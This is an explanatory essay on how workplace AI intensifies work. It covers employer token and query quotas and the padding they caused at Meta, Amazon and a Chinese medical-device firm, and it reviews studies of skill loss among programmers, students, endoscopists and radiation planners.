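If AI saves the analyst three hours, she could spend them learning to do the work properly, or go home. But if she is given another report to write, she is as short of time as before and has the same reason to delegate that one too.

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. They describe employees working faster, taking on a wider range of tasks and working during more hours of the day, often without being asked.

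Product managers and designers started writing code. People sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, so the day had fewer breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI working on some in the background. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but concluded that "you just work the same amount or even more."

Some of this may have built skill, since a designer who writes code for the first time could learn a lot if she does some of the thinking. But engineers at the company also corrected colleagues' AI-assisted code and finished work that others had left half done, which suggests that at least some people had taken on tasks they couldn't complete. This added to the engineers' own workload. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* describes a similar burden on managers,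 who have to check AI output and coach their teams under the same or greater pressure to deliver.

Ranganathan and Ye argue that using AI leads to more use of it. AI speeds up some tasks, people come to expect that speed, and workers rely on AI more to meet the expectation. Ye told Counts, in an interview for Berkeley's business school, that "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". Workers felt this pressure largely because they saw how much their colleagues were doing. The article doesn't describe managers formally shortening deadlines, though they plausibly could.

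Suppose a report takes 8 hours by hand and 5 with AI, and a manager sets deadlines according to how long reports usually take. Once most of the team uses AI, the manager allows only 5 hours. An analyst who still works by hand now finishes three hours late. Even if she doesn't want to delegate, her colleagues' use of AI has led to a deadline she can meet only by using it too. If the manager had left the deadline at 8 hours, the colleagues would have kept the time they saved and the analyst could have continued working by hand.

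The study is good evidence that this kind of pressure can arise even without orders from managers. It can't show how common the pattern is or how many hours it adds, because it covers one company in an industry that uses AI heavily, and the article gives no figures for hours worked. With no similar company without AI for comparison, it also can't rule out that the company became busier in those eight months for other reasons.

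In the Alibaba trial, the top-rated agents used some of the time they saved to serve other customers. They did this within a shift, so it doesn't show that anyone's day got longer.

Payroll records or time diaries could settle the matter if they covered the same workers before and after their employer introduced AI, along with similar workers elsewhere who didn't have it. Payroll records could miss much of what Ranganathan and Ye describe, because a salaried employee who sends prompts over lunch has the same recorded hours as one who takes the break. Time diaries would be more likely to capture this work. Researchers would also need to know the deadlines, since people can work the same hours but have less time for each task.

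## What happens when employers reward AI use itself?

Rewarding AI use gets more people to try it, but it also leads some to use it for things nobody needs. At a Chinese company that let researchers read its staff's queries, nearly a third of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Sales rose after the company halved its quota for AI use. It is much less clear whether such rewards make people give AI work they would otherwise have done themselves.

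A deadline pushes workers toward AI indirectly, since the employer only wants the work on time. A usage mandate, which requires staff to use AI a minimum amount, pushes them directly. An analyst who writes a good report without AI and delivers it on time has met her deadline but may have fallen short of the mandate.

### From encouraging AI to counting it

Employers often count AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). In the spring of 2026, some Silicon Valley executives treated "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, as a sign of a good employee.

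Meta had announced its policy the previous November. Janelle Gale, its head of people, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. She wrote that Meta wanted "to recognize people who are helping us get there faster", as quoted in HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). The policy didn't apply to reviews for 2025, but The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) reported that Meta was already encouraging employees to list achievements with AI in their self-assessments.

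Meta officially planned to reward employees for what they achieved with AI, but impact is harder to measure than token use. One employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after the AI model Claude, which showed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages about 700 million for each of some 85,000 employees. The top user consumed 281 billion, about 400 times the average, and Munis estimated that this could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees had left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

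Meta hadn't asked for the leaderboard. The employee took it down in April, two days after the press reported on it, and Meta says that was also the employee's decision.

### What staff thought their managers were watching

Accounts conflict on how much token use mattered at Meta. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, warned staff in April that it was not a measure of impact. Yet Meta's performance system tracked it among hundreds of metrics, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准*, a Chinese news article based on reporting by The Information. About two dozen people laid off in May have sued Meta. They allege that heavier AI users received labels such as "AI Native", and that people on health or family leave lost out because they couldn't build up usage. Meta denies the allegations.

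A Meta spokesman told WIRED that the company never used those labels to evaluate performance. That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's report that Meta's September review guidance replaced references to "usage of AI" and to the "AI Native" designation. Perhaps managers ignored those references in the earlier guidance, but an employee reading it would have had good reason to think the labels affected reviews, especially as Meta was offering its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more.

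Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, a platform for developers. The company called it an informal tracker created by a group of employees, the Miami Herald reported, but Amazon also had an official target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes how some staff automated unnecessary tasks to show managers that they were using AI. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that it wasn't clear a high score earned them much more than "brownie points".

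Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard in May, explaining that it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected Amazon had closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, including one who had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough.

Like that employee, a Microsoft engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* wasn't trying to win anything. The engineer was tokenmaxxing to avoid being seen as using too few tokens. People can have this fear without knowing how managers use the figures, as long as they know managers can see them. These accounts come from a few people, mostly anonymous, so they can't establish how many workers feel such pressure.

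### A quota of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on how people respond comes from a company that set an official quota, with a penalty for missing it. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large maker of medical devices in China, which they call MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave about 5,000 non-production employees an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to write a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60.

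Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month. It gave employees a formal warning the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The company introduced the quota everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, and some of these employees would probably have tried the assistant anyway. But the jump in April is large enough that the quota very likely caused most of it. Despite the threat of a fine, about four in ten employees had not sent a single query after three months.

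Those who did use the assistant often stopped once they had done enough. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no more than 220. The totals would have varied more if employees had used the assistant as their work required. They also made many of their queries late in the month, with each of the last few workdays accounting for 7% to 8% of queries, compared with about 3% for each workday in the first half.

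Gong and colleagues could also read the queries. They classed 31% as low quality, meaning that the query exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month or that a language model judged it personal or off-task. The model agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000. The true share of padding may be higher, since this measure misses reworded repeats and sensible questions whose answers the employee didn't want.

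### What happened when the company halved the quota

In July, headquarters lowered the target from 200 queries to 100 after complaints that meeting it took too much time. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as binding, while others took it as a guideline that needed confirming. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

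This muddle made it possible to compare branches that had switched with branches that hadn't. Suppose that monthly queries per employee fall from 95 to 65 in a branch that switches to the lower target, and meanwhile rise from 90 to 92 in one that doesn't. We can use the second branch to estimate what would have happened in the first without the change, so the estimated effect of the lower target is −30 − 2 = −32 queries. Anything that affects both branches equally, such as a holiday or a new product, cancels out. Gong and colleagues made this comparison across all the branches and also adjusted for lasting differences between employees. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

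| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower target | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −40 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −32 to −20 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −12 to +6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +13% |

Total use fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. As a hypothetical example, one salesperson has 120 useful questions for the assistant each month and another has 40. If the monthly target is 200 queries, the first adds 80 pointless ones and the second adds 160. If the target is 100, the first adds none and the second adds 60. Their combined total falls from 400 to 220, but the number of useful questions stays at 160.

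Padding is a reasonable choice for the second salesperson. At half a minute each, 160 pointless queries take her 80 minutes, which is worth roughly 80 yuan at average pay. That is less than the fine, and her employer pays for the time.

Some padding continued under the lower target, with 11% of active users' monthly totals at exactly 100 and 18% of queries still low quality. But a quarter of the totals were now above 110, so more people were using the assistant beyond what the company required. Queries most closely related to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month.

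The finding that useful queries hardly changed is not certain, because the range includes a loss of 12 a month, which would be a substantial drop from the earlier average of around 60. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss grew and came close to statistical significance. Even then, most of the total decline came from low-quality queries.

### Why did sales rise?

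The rise in sales is the most striking result and the hardest to explain. Saved time can't easily account for it, because even if each of the 26 low-quality queries had taken five minutes, dropping them would free up just over two hours a month, little more than 1% of a full-time job. Gong and colleagues suggest that employees may also have used AI for better purposes, or that the rush to fill the quota had been disrupting sales at the end of the month. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

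Individual sales figures were available for just over 500 employees in eight branches. The result held up when the researchers left out any one branch, and sales in the branches that switched had not been rising faster beforehand. But the branches were not randomly assigned to switch. If the local managers who acted quickly on the memo were also making other improvements that summer, part of the apparent effect of the lower quota would come from those improvements. The two groups of branches had similar staff, and the differences in their earlier AI use were not statistically significant, so this is less likely but still possible.

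The study also doesn't show whether 100 is the right target, or whether having no target would be better. It didn't measure skill, either. The researchers saw what employees asked, but not whether they used the answers. A salesperson who gets her customer profile in 10 minutes might remember less about the hospital than if she had spent an hour going through its records, or she might spend the 50 minutes she saved talking to its doctors. To find out, researchers would have to test what sales staff know when they don't have the assistant.

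### Empty use, first experience or delegation

Employers have a reasonable case for mandates. Learning to use a new tool takes time now and saves time later, and a worker whose manager judges her on this month's output may never start. Suppose the tool takes five hours to learn and then saves one hour a month. She is behind for the first five months, but ahead by seven hours after a year. A temporary push could benefit both her and her employer. Gong and colleagues add that employers can't easily reward productive use directly, because they rarely see how much a given use of AI was worth.

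Some executives go further and claim that very heavy use is a sign of very high productivity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Bosworth said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". But Huang's company profits when people use more AI, and Bosworth was describing one engineer, who may already have been his best before using AI. Heavy users may have been more productive to begin with, as in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft, so forcing others to use more won't necessarily raise their output. Any link between use and output may also weaken once people start using tokens just to raise their count.

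Running AI on pointless tasks to raise a usage count is probably the response that least harms a worker's skills. An analyst who has an agent summarise old emails overnight, then writes her report herself, wastes her employer's money but still practises writing reports. She could lose that practice if she lets AI write the report because her use is being counted. A few Meta employees told WIRED they had felt pressure to use AI where it didn't make sense, which suggests that this happens but doesn't show how often.

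The effect probably depends on what the employer counts. Suppose the analyst asks five short questions about lease accounting and gets answers of 300 words each, using roughly 2,000 tokens in total. Her colleague uploads 150,000 words of company accounts and asks for a finished report, which takes at least 200,000 tokens. He has used about a hundred times as many tokens as she has, but she has made five times as many queries. A token count therefore favours delegation, especially to agents that run for hours, while a query count favours asking questions.

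MedTech Corp measured AI use by counting queries. Before it lowered the target, over 90% of queries were requests for information or advice, and only about 6% to 7% were requests to produce something. The quota seems to have led to many questions but little delegation. After the change, the share of requests to produce something rose somewhat, so people may have delegated slightly more when they were freer to choose. A token quota at a software company could well have a different effect, but nobody has published a comparable study of one.

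### From quotas to spending caps

Employers began to retreat in the middle of 2026, mainly because of the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use by June. A consultant at Bain & Company told the Associated Press that token costs at large client firms had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month per developer, a firm with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month. One Microsoft employee reportedly spent $28,000 in 28 days before the company cracked down (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*). Meta may have had another reason, since the Financial Times reported in June that Google was limiting the tokens it supplied to Meta (recounted in Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*).

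Most firms spent far less on AI. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp in which the top 1% of firms spent that much, while the median firm spent $11.38. Only a small group of companies practiced tokenmaxxing, and several of them build or sell AI.

A cap removes the reason to waste tokens, but workers still have to choose which uses to give up. Someone with a report due tonight might well stop asking questions out of curiosity and keep the delegation that saves her the most time.

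In September, Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Managers are to consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems instead. By then AI agents were assisting with 93% of the company's code changes, so measuring who used AI would hardly have distinguished one engineer from another. Token use has kept rising even though Meta no longer rewards it, as staff try out a new agent called Hatch, which the company encourages but doesn't require.

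On October 27, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers to put the outcome ahead of the choice of tools, as described in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Under the new guidance, an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current AI has made "a finding, not a failing", and should explain to colleagues and a manager why AI doesn't help. Terkowitz called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

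Amazon still tracks AI use. Terkowitz wrote that measures of it still "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and encouraged managers to find out why the lightest users on their teams use AI so little and whether the heaviest users produce correspondingly more. The company also remains "certain" that AI will be at the centre of software engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

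Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out a risk in taking the guidance at its word. An engineer who reports that AI doesn't help with her work and stops using it may land in the bottom tenth of users, the group her manager is supposed to look into. A good manager will ask her why and accept a sensible answer. But an engineer who isn't sure she has a good manager can protect herself by leaving an agent running.

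## How much skill is lost when work is delegated?

People usually learn less from an unfamiliar task when they delegate it. In the best-known trial, programmers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the code they had just written, compared with 67% for those without one. There is less evidence that experienced workers lose skills they already have. A study of Polish doctors found a decline, but two other studies of the same procedure found none. None of these studies measured whether a lost skill comes back with practice.

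### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin gave their 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The averages of 50% and 67% come from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large (0.74 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding that programmers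 with AI scored lower.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who used AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so anyone who fixed them alone had practised what the quiz tested. Programmers also need debugging skills to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin then grouped the people with AI by what they did on screen.

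| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
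| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and took only a few minutes longer than the fastest delegators. People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest and were also the slowest. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

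The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between 39% for delegators and 65% for those who asked questions doesn't show that a delegator could have raised her score by asking questions instead. Someone who already half understands this kind of library can ask a good question about it and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway, while someone who is lost may not know what to ask and so pastes in the code. One or two unusual programmers could also have changed the average of such a small group a lot.

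The trial has other limits. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks and got $150 regardless of how much they learned. They also had no reason to expect to use Trio again, whereas a programmer who needed it at work would use it again and have another chance to learn. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that write code with little human involvement, since their participants at least had to think about what to ask.

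### Hints and answers

A school experiment gives better evidence on whether the kind of help matters, because the researchers chose which pupils got which kind. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial covered four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others had a version that used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes.

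KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils with no AI, and pupils with a version that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the hint group scored about the same as them. A teacher who looked only at the practice problems would have thought both chatbots were helping pupils learn.

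Hints probably protect learning better than answers do, but the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the answer, because the hint version of the chatbot also drew on what teachers knew about the problems. Students who used a chatbot designed to teach did no better on the test than students who used a textbook.

Adults doing short tasks show a similar pattern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked through a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

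| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass that check only by copying answers from the AI, so the group without AI kept only its stronger members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

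In the second experiment, 61% of the people who had AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. Working alone on the final problems, they solved 65%. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

The people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than people who never had it. It's implausible that leaving the assistant unused improved their fractions, so they were probably better at them, or more motivated, from the start. The groups scored about the same on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed the difference. The people who asked for hints may also have been better or more motivated from the start.

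The people without AI had just practised on 11 or 12 similar problems, and most of those with AI had practised less, so much of the gap may come from a missed warm-up rather than from forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. The skipping may be more worrying. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers find their own work slow and tiring by comparison, which would make them more likely to delegate the next task too. But skipping may be less common at work, because participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, while an employee who skipped a report would have to explain why.

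### When AI helped people learn

In other experiments, people learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose who could use AI. On a five-question test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI (by 0.24 standard deviations).

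The gains are small, since 7.2 points is about a third of one question. But the experiment included a delayed test, which Shen and Tamkin's didn't, and there was still an average gain after a week.

Students with access to AI spent somewhat less of their time writing and somewhat more reading and searching. Most of those who used AI (61%) worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. Only 9%, probably fewer than ten people, had it do the work for them. Students with access handed in better essays than those without it in the first session, but not a week later, when they had to write alone. So the experiment is good evidence that access to AI needn't reduce learning, but it provides little evidence about people who delegate.

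The two trials may have had different results because the researchers gave different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to work as fast as they could for a flat fee. An analyst with a report due tonight is in a position more like the programmers'. But the trials also differed in subject matter and participants, and nobody has varied only the instructions.

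The results look worse for AI use after a longer delay. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and that those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Some workers have also improved. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers could tell which passages in the AI's drafts were good enough to learn from. Contractor and Reyes also cite evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' call centre study that is consistent with agents having learned from the assistant. In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults kept some of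 their gains in the follow-up without AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* examines competitive programmers' practice records, which suggest help from AI because they show more solutions that were right first time, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among programmers who reached the ICPC, a university contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted further in this direction tended to do better without AI. However, a programmer who is simply improving will also get more solutions right first time. The result also leaves out anyone who relied on AI so much that they failed to qualify, and the paper favours this explanation for the positive link.

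Results for programming as a whole are inconclusive. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 23 studies and found that AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations. It estimated a gain of 0.14 in learning, measured by exams, with an interval from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, because it combines students who had AI write their code with students who had it explain things.

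In two studies, people judged AI's effects on them fairly accurately. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had in fact learned more. Contractor and Reyes's students expected AI to raise their scores, and those who had been allowed to use it estimated the size of the effect quite well. These results don't rule out that people fail to notice a slow decline in skill over years.

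### Do experienced workers lose skills?

To study deskilling, researchers need to observe people who were already skilled before they had AI as they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did this with 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

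In late 2021 the clinics installed AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before installation, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed with the AI off (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them.

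But all the doctors started using AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

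Suppose that 40% of the earlier patients had adenomas and the doctors found them in 70% of those cases. They would have detected adenomas in 28% of the earlier patients. If only 32% of the later patients had adenomas, equally skilled doctors would have detected them in 22.4% of the later patients. This difference between the patients would produce almost exactly the fall that Budzyń and colleagues observed, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

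The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the doctors had spent looking.

A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI would avoid this problem, because changes in patients or workload would affect both groups alike. After some months, researchers would turn the AI off and compare the groups. The Polish clinics did randomise AI use, but by day rather than by doctor, so their data can't be used to compare doctors who had been exposed to AI with doctors who hadn't.

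Some other results from the same clinics don't fit well with the idea that doctors lost skill. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also less than before the clinics had AI. A change in patients or workload would explain both declines. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the published objections to the study and calls the finding "contested".

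In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested another interpretation, that doctors with AI spend less effort watching for growths and more on other parts of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

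| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in these doctors' performance from before they had AI to after they stopped using it. This result is less certain because three of the seven doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

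For the experienced doctors, the interval around the result includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Like the Polish study, it also compares different periods, so it could miss a decline if something else improved detection in the meantime.

Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors for three years at a single centre where half the examination rooms had AI. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system, and the study left out novices.

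Together, these studies suggest that a large, general loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, though a smaller loss is still possible. The findings may not apply to workers who delegate a whole task. An endoscopist using AI still steers the instrument, looks at the screen and removes the growths, so she gets a lot of practice, which the analyst's colleague gives up when he sends off a report written by AI.

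### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

Planning radiation treatment is closer to delegation, because AI can draft the whole plan. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) at a North American hospital system that had introduced such a tool. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched 52 sessions in which staff talked through their work as they did it.

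Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But a few months in, a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He now sensed at once that something was wrong with a complicated plan less often than he used to. A dosimetrist who would normally have made three or four plans by hand before choosing one now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plans looked good enough. One administrator asked what exactly the problem was if everything looked good.

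By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from people doing their own jobs over a long period, and because the staff described how the change came about, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lost. The researchers don't report timing anyone before the tool arrived, and a couple of people in a workshop are too few to estimate an average. The study also had no comparison hospital without the tool. Repeated discussions about AI and expertise may also have led people to blame AI for ordinary doubts about their work.

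Not everyone reported a decline. Senior staff often ignored the AI on unusual cases, and Ehsan and colleagues worried more about newer staff who had never become good at planning by hand. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. Another had his team guess the AI's plan before running it. These habits may well help, but nobody tested whether people who kept them up stayed more skilled.

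### Do lost skills come back?

None of these studies measured recovery, which would require finding workers whose skill had declined, letting them practise without AI and testing them again. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months after giving it up, but as a group they had lost no measurable skill to recover. Pedersen and colleagues also pooled all the colonoscopies from that period, so the average could have hidden poor performance in the first week or two followed by recovery.

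Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the drop they found might have disappeared after a few more problems, or by the next morning. Contractor and Reyes's test after a week and Barcaui's after 45 days measured how much people remembered of what they had studied. Neither test measured whether those who had learned less could catch up.

It is also hard to say how fast skills fade at work. The hospital studies followed people in their own jobs for months or years, but none randomly assigned workers to work with or without AI. The randomised trials lasted from about 15 minutes to a few classroom sessions and mostly involved students or people recruited online. We can't use a 17-point gap on a quiz after one new task to predict how much worse a programmer will be after a year of delegating, because she will have delegated some things she already knew how to do and learned other things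 despite delegating.

The two dosimetrists in the workshop could still make a plan by hand, but more slowly, which suggests that their skill had faded but not disappeared. A hospital could find out more by timing its staff before it introduces such a tool, again after a year of using it, and again after a month of planning by hand.

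## Why would an informed decision-maker accept the loss?

An informed decision-maker may accept a loss of skill because the extra output comes straight away, while the loss builds up over years. Someone who cares more about the next few years than about the distant future can reasonably make that trade. The worker does worse when a manager with a shorter horizon makes it for her. These conclusions come from mathematical models and are sensitive to their assumptions. In the example below, the long-run loss disappears if people learn more than a fifth as much from working with AI as from working alone.

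### One worker and one decision-maker

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker and a decision-maker who chooses how much she uses AI. The decision-maker may be her manager or the worker herself, and knows exactly what AI use will do to her skill. Her output at any moment is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what she produces on the work she does alone, and the second is what she produces with AI.

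| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of the work) | chosen by the decision-maker |
| S | The worker's current skill | starts at 1 |
| S̄ | Her full potential, which she reaches by practising without AI | 1 |
| α | AI's own contribution, whatever her skill | 1 |
| β | How much AI's contribution depends on her expertise | 1 |
| γ | How quickly the returns to AI use diminish | 1 |
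| κ | How fast skill builds up or fades, per year | 0.3 |
| δ | The decision-maker's discount rate, per year | 0.1 or 0.5 |

At a discount rate of 0.1, output five years from now counts for 61% as much as output today, but at a rate of 0.5 it counts for 8%.

Skill changes according to

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

so it moves towards S̄(1 − u). A worker who uses AI for a quarter of her work ends up with three quarters of her potential. At κ = 0.3, she gets halfway there in about 2.3 years. If she gives up AI, her skill recovers at the same rate.

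### A worked example

The example uses Caosun and Aral's formulas, but the values and calculations are not theirs. Because β is 1, output simplifies to S + u − u². A small increase in AI use therefore adds 1 − 2u to current output per unit of increase.

It also slows the growth of skill by κS̄, or 0.3 a year. Each unit of lost skill costs 1/(δ + κ) in future output, because the gap closes at rate κ and the decision-maker discounts whatever remains at rate δ. The best choice is to increase AI use until the gain equals the cost:

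1 − 2u = κ/(δ + κ)

With δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.75, so the best u is 0.125. A manager with δ = 0.5 puts the loss at only 0.375 and chooses a u of about 0.31.

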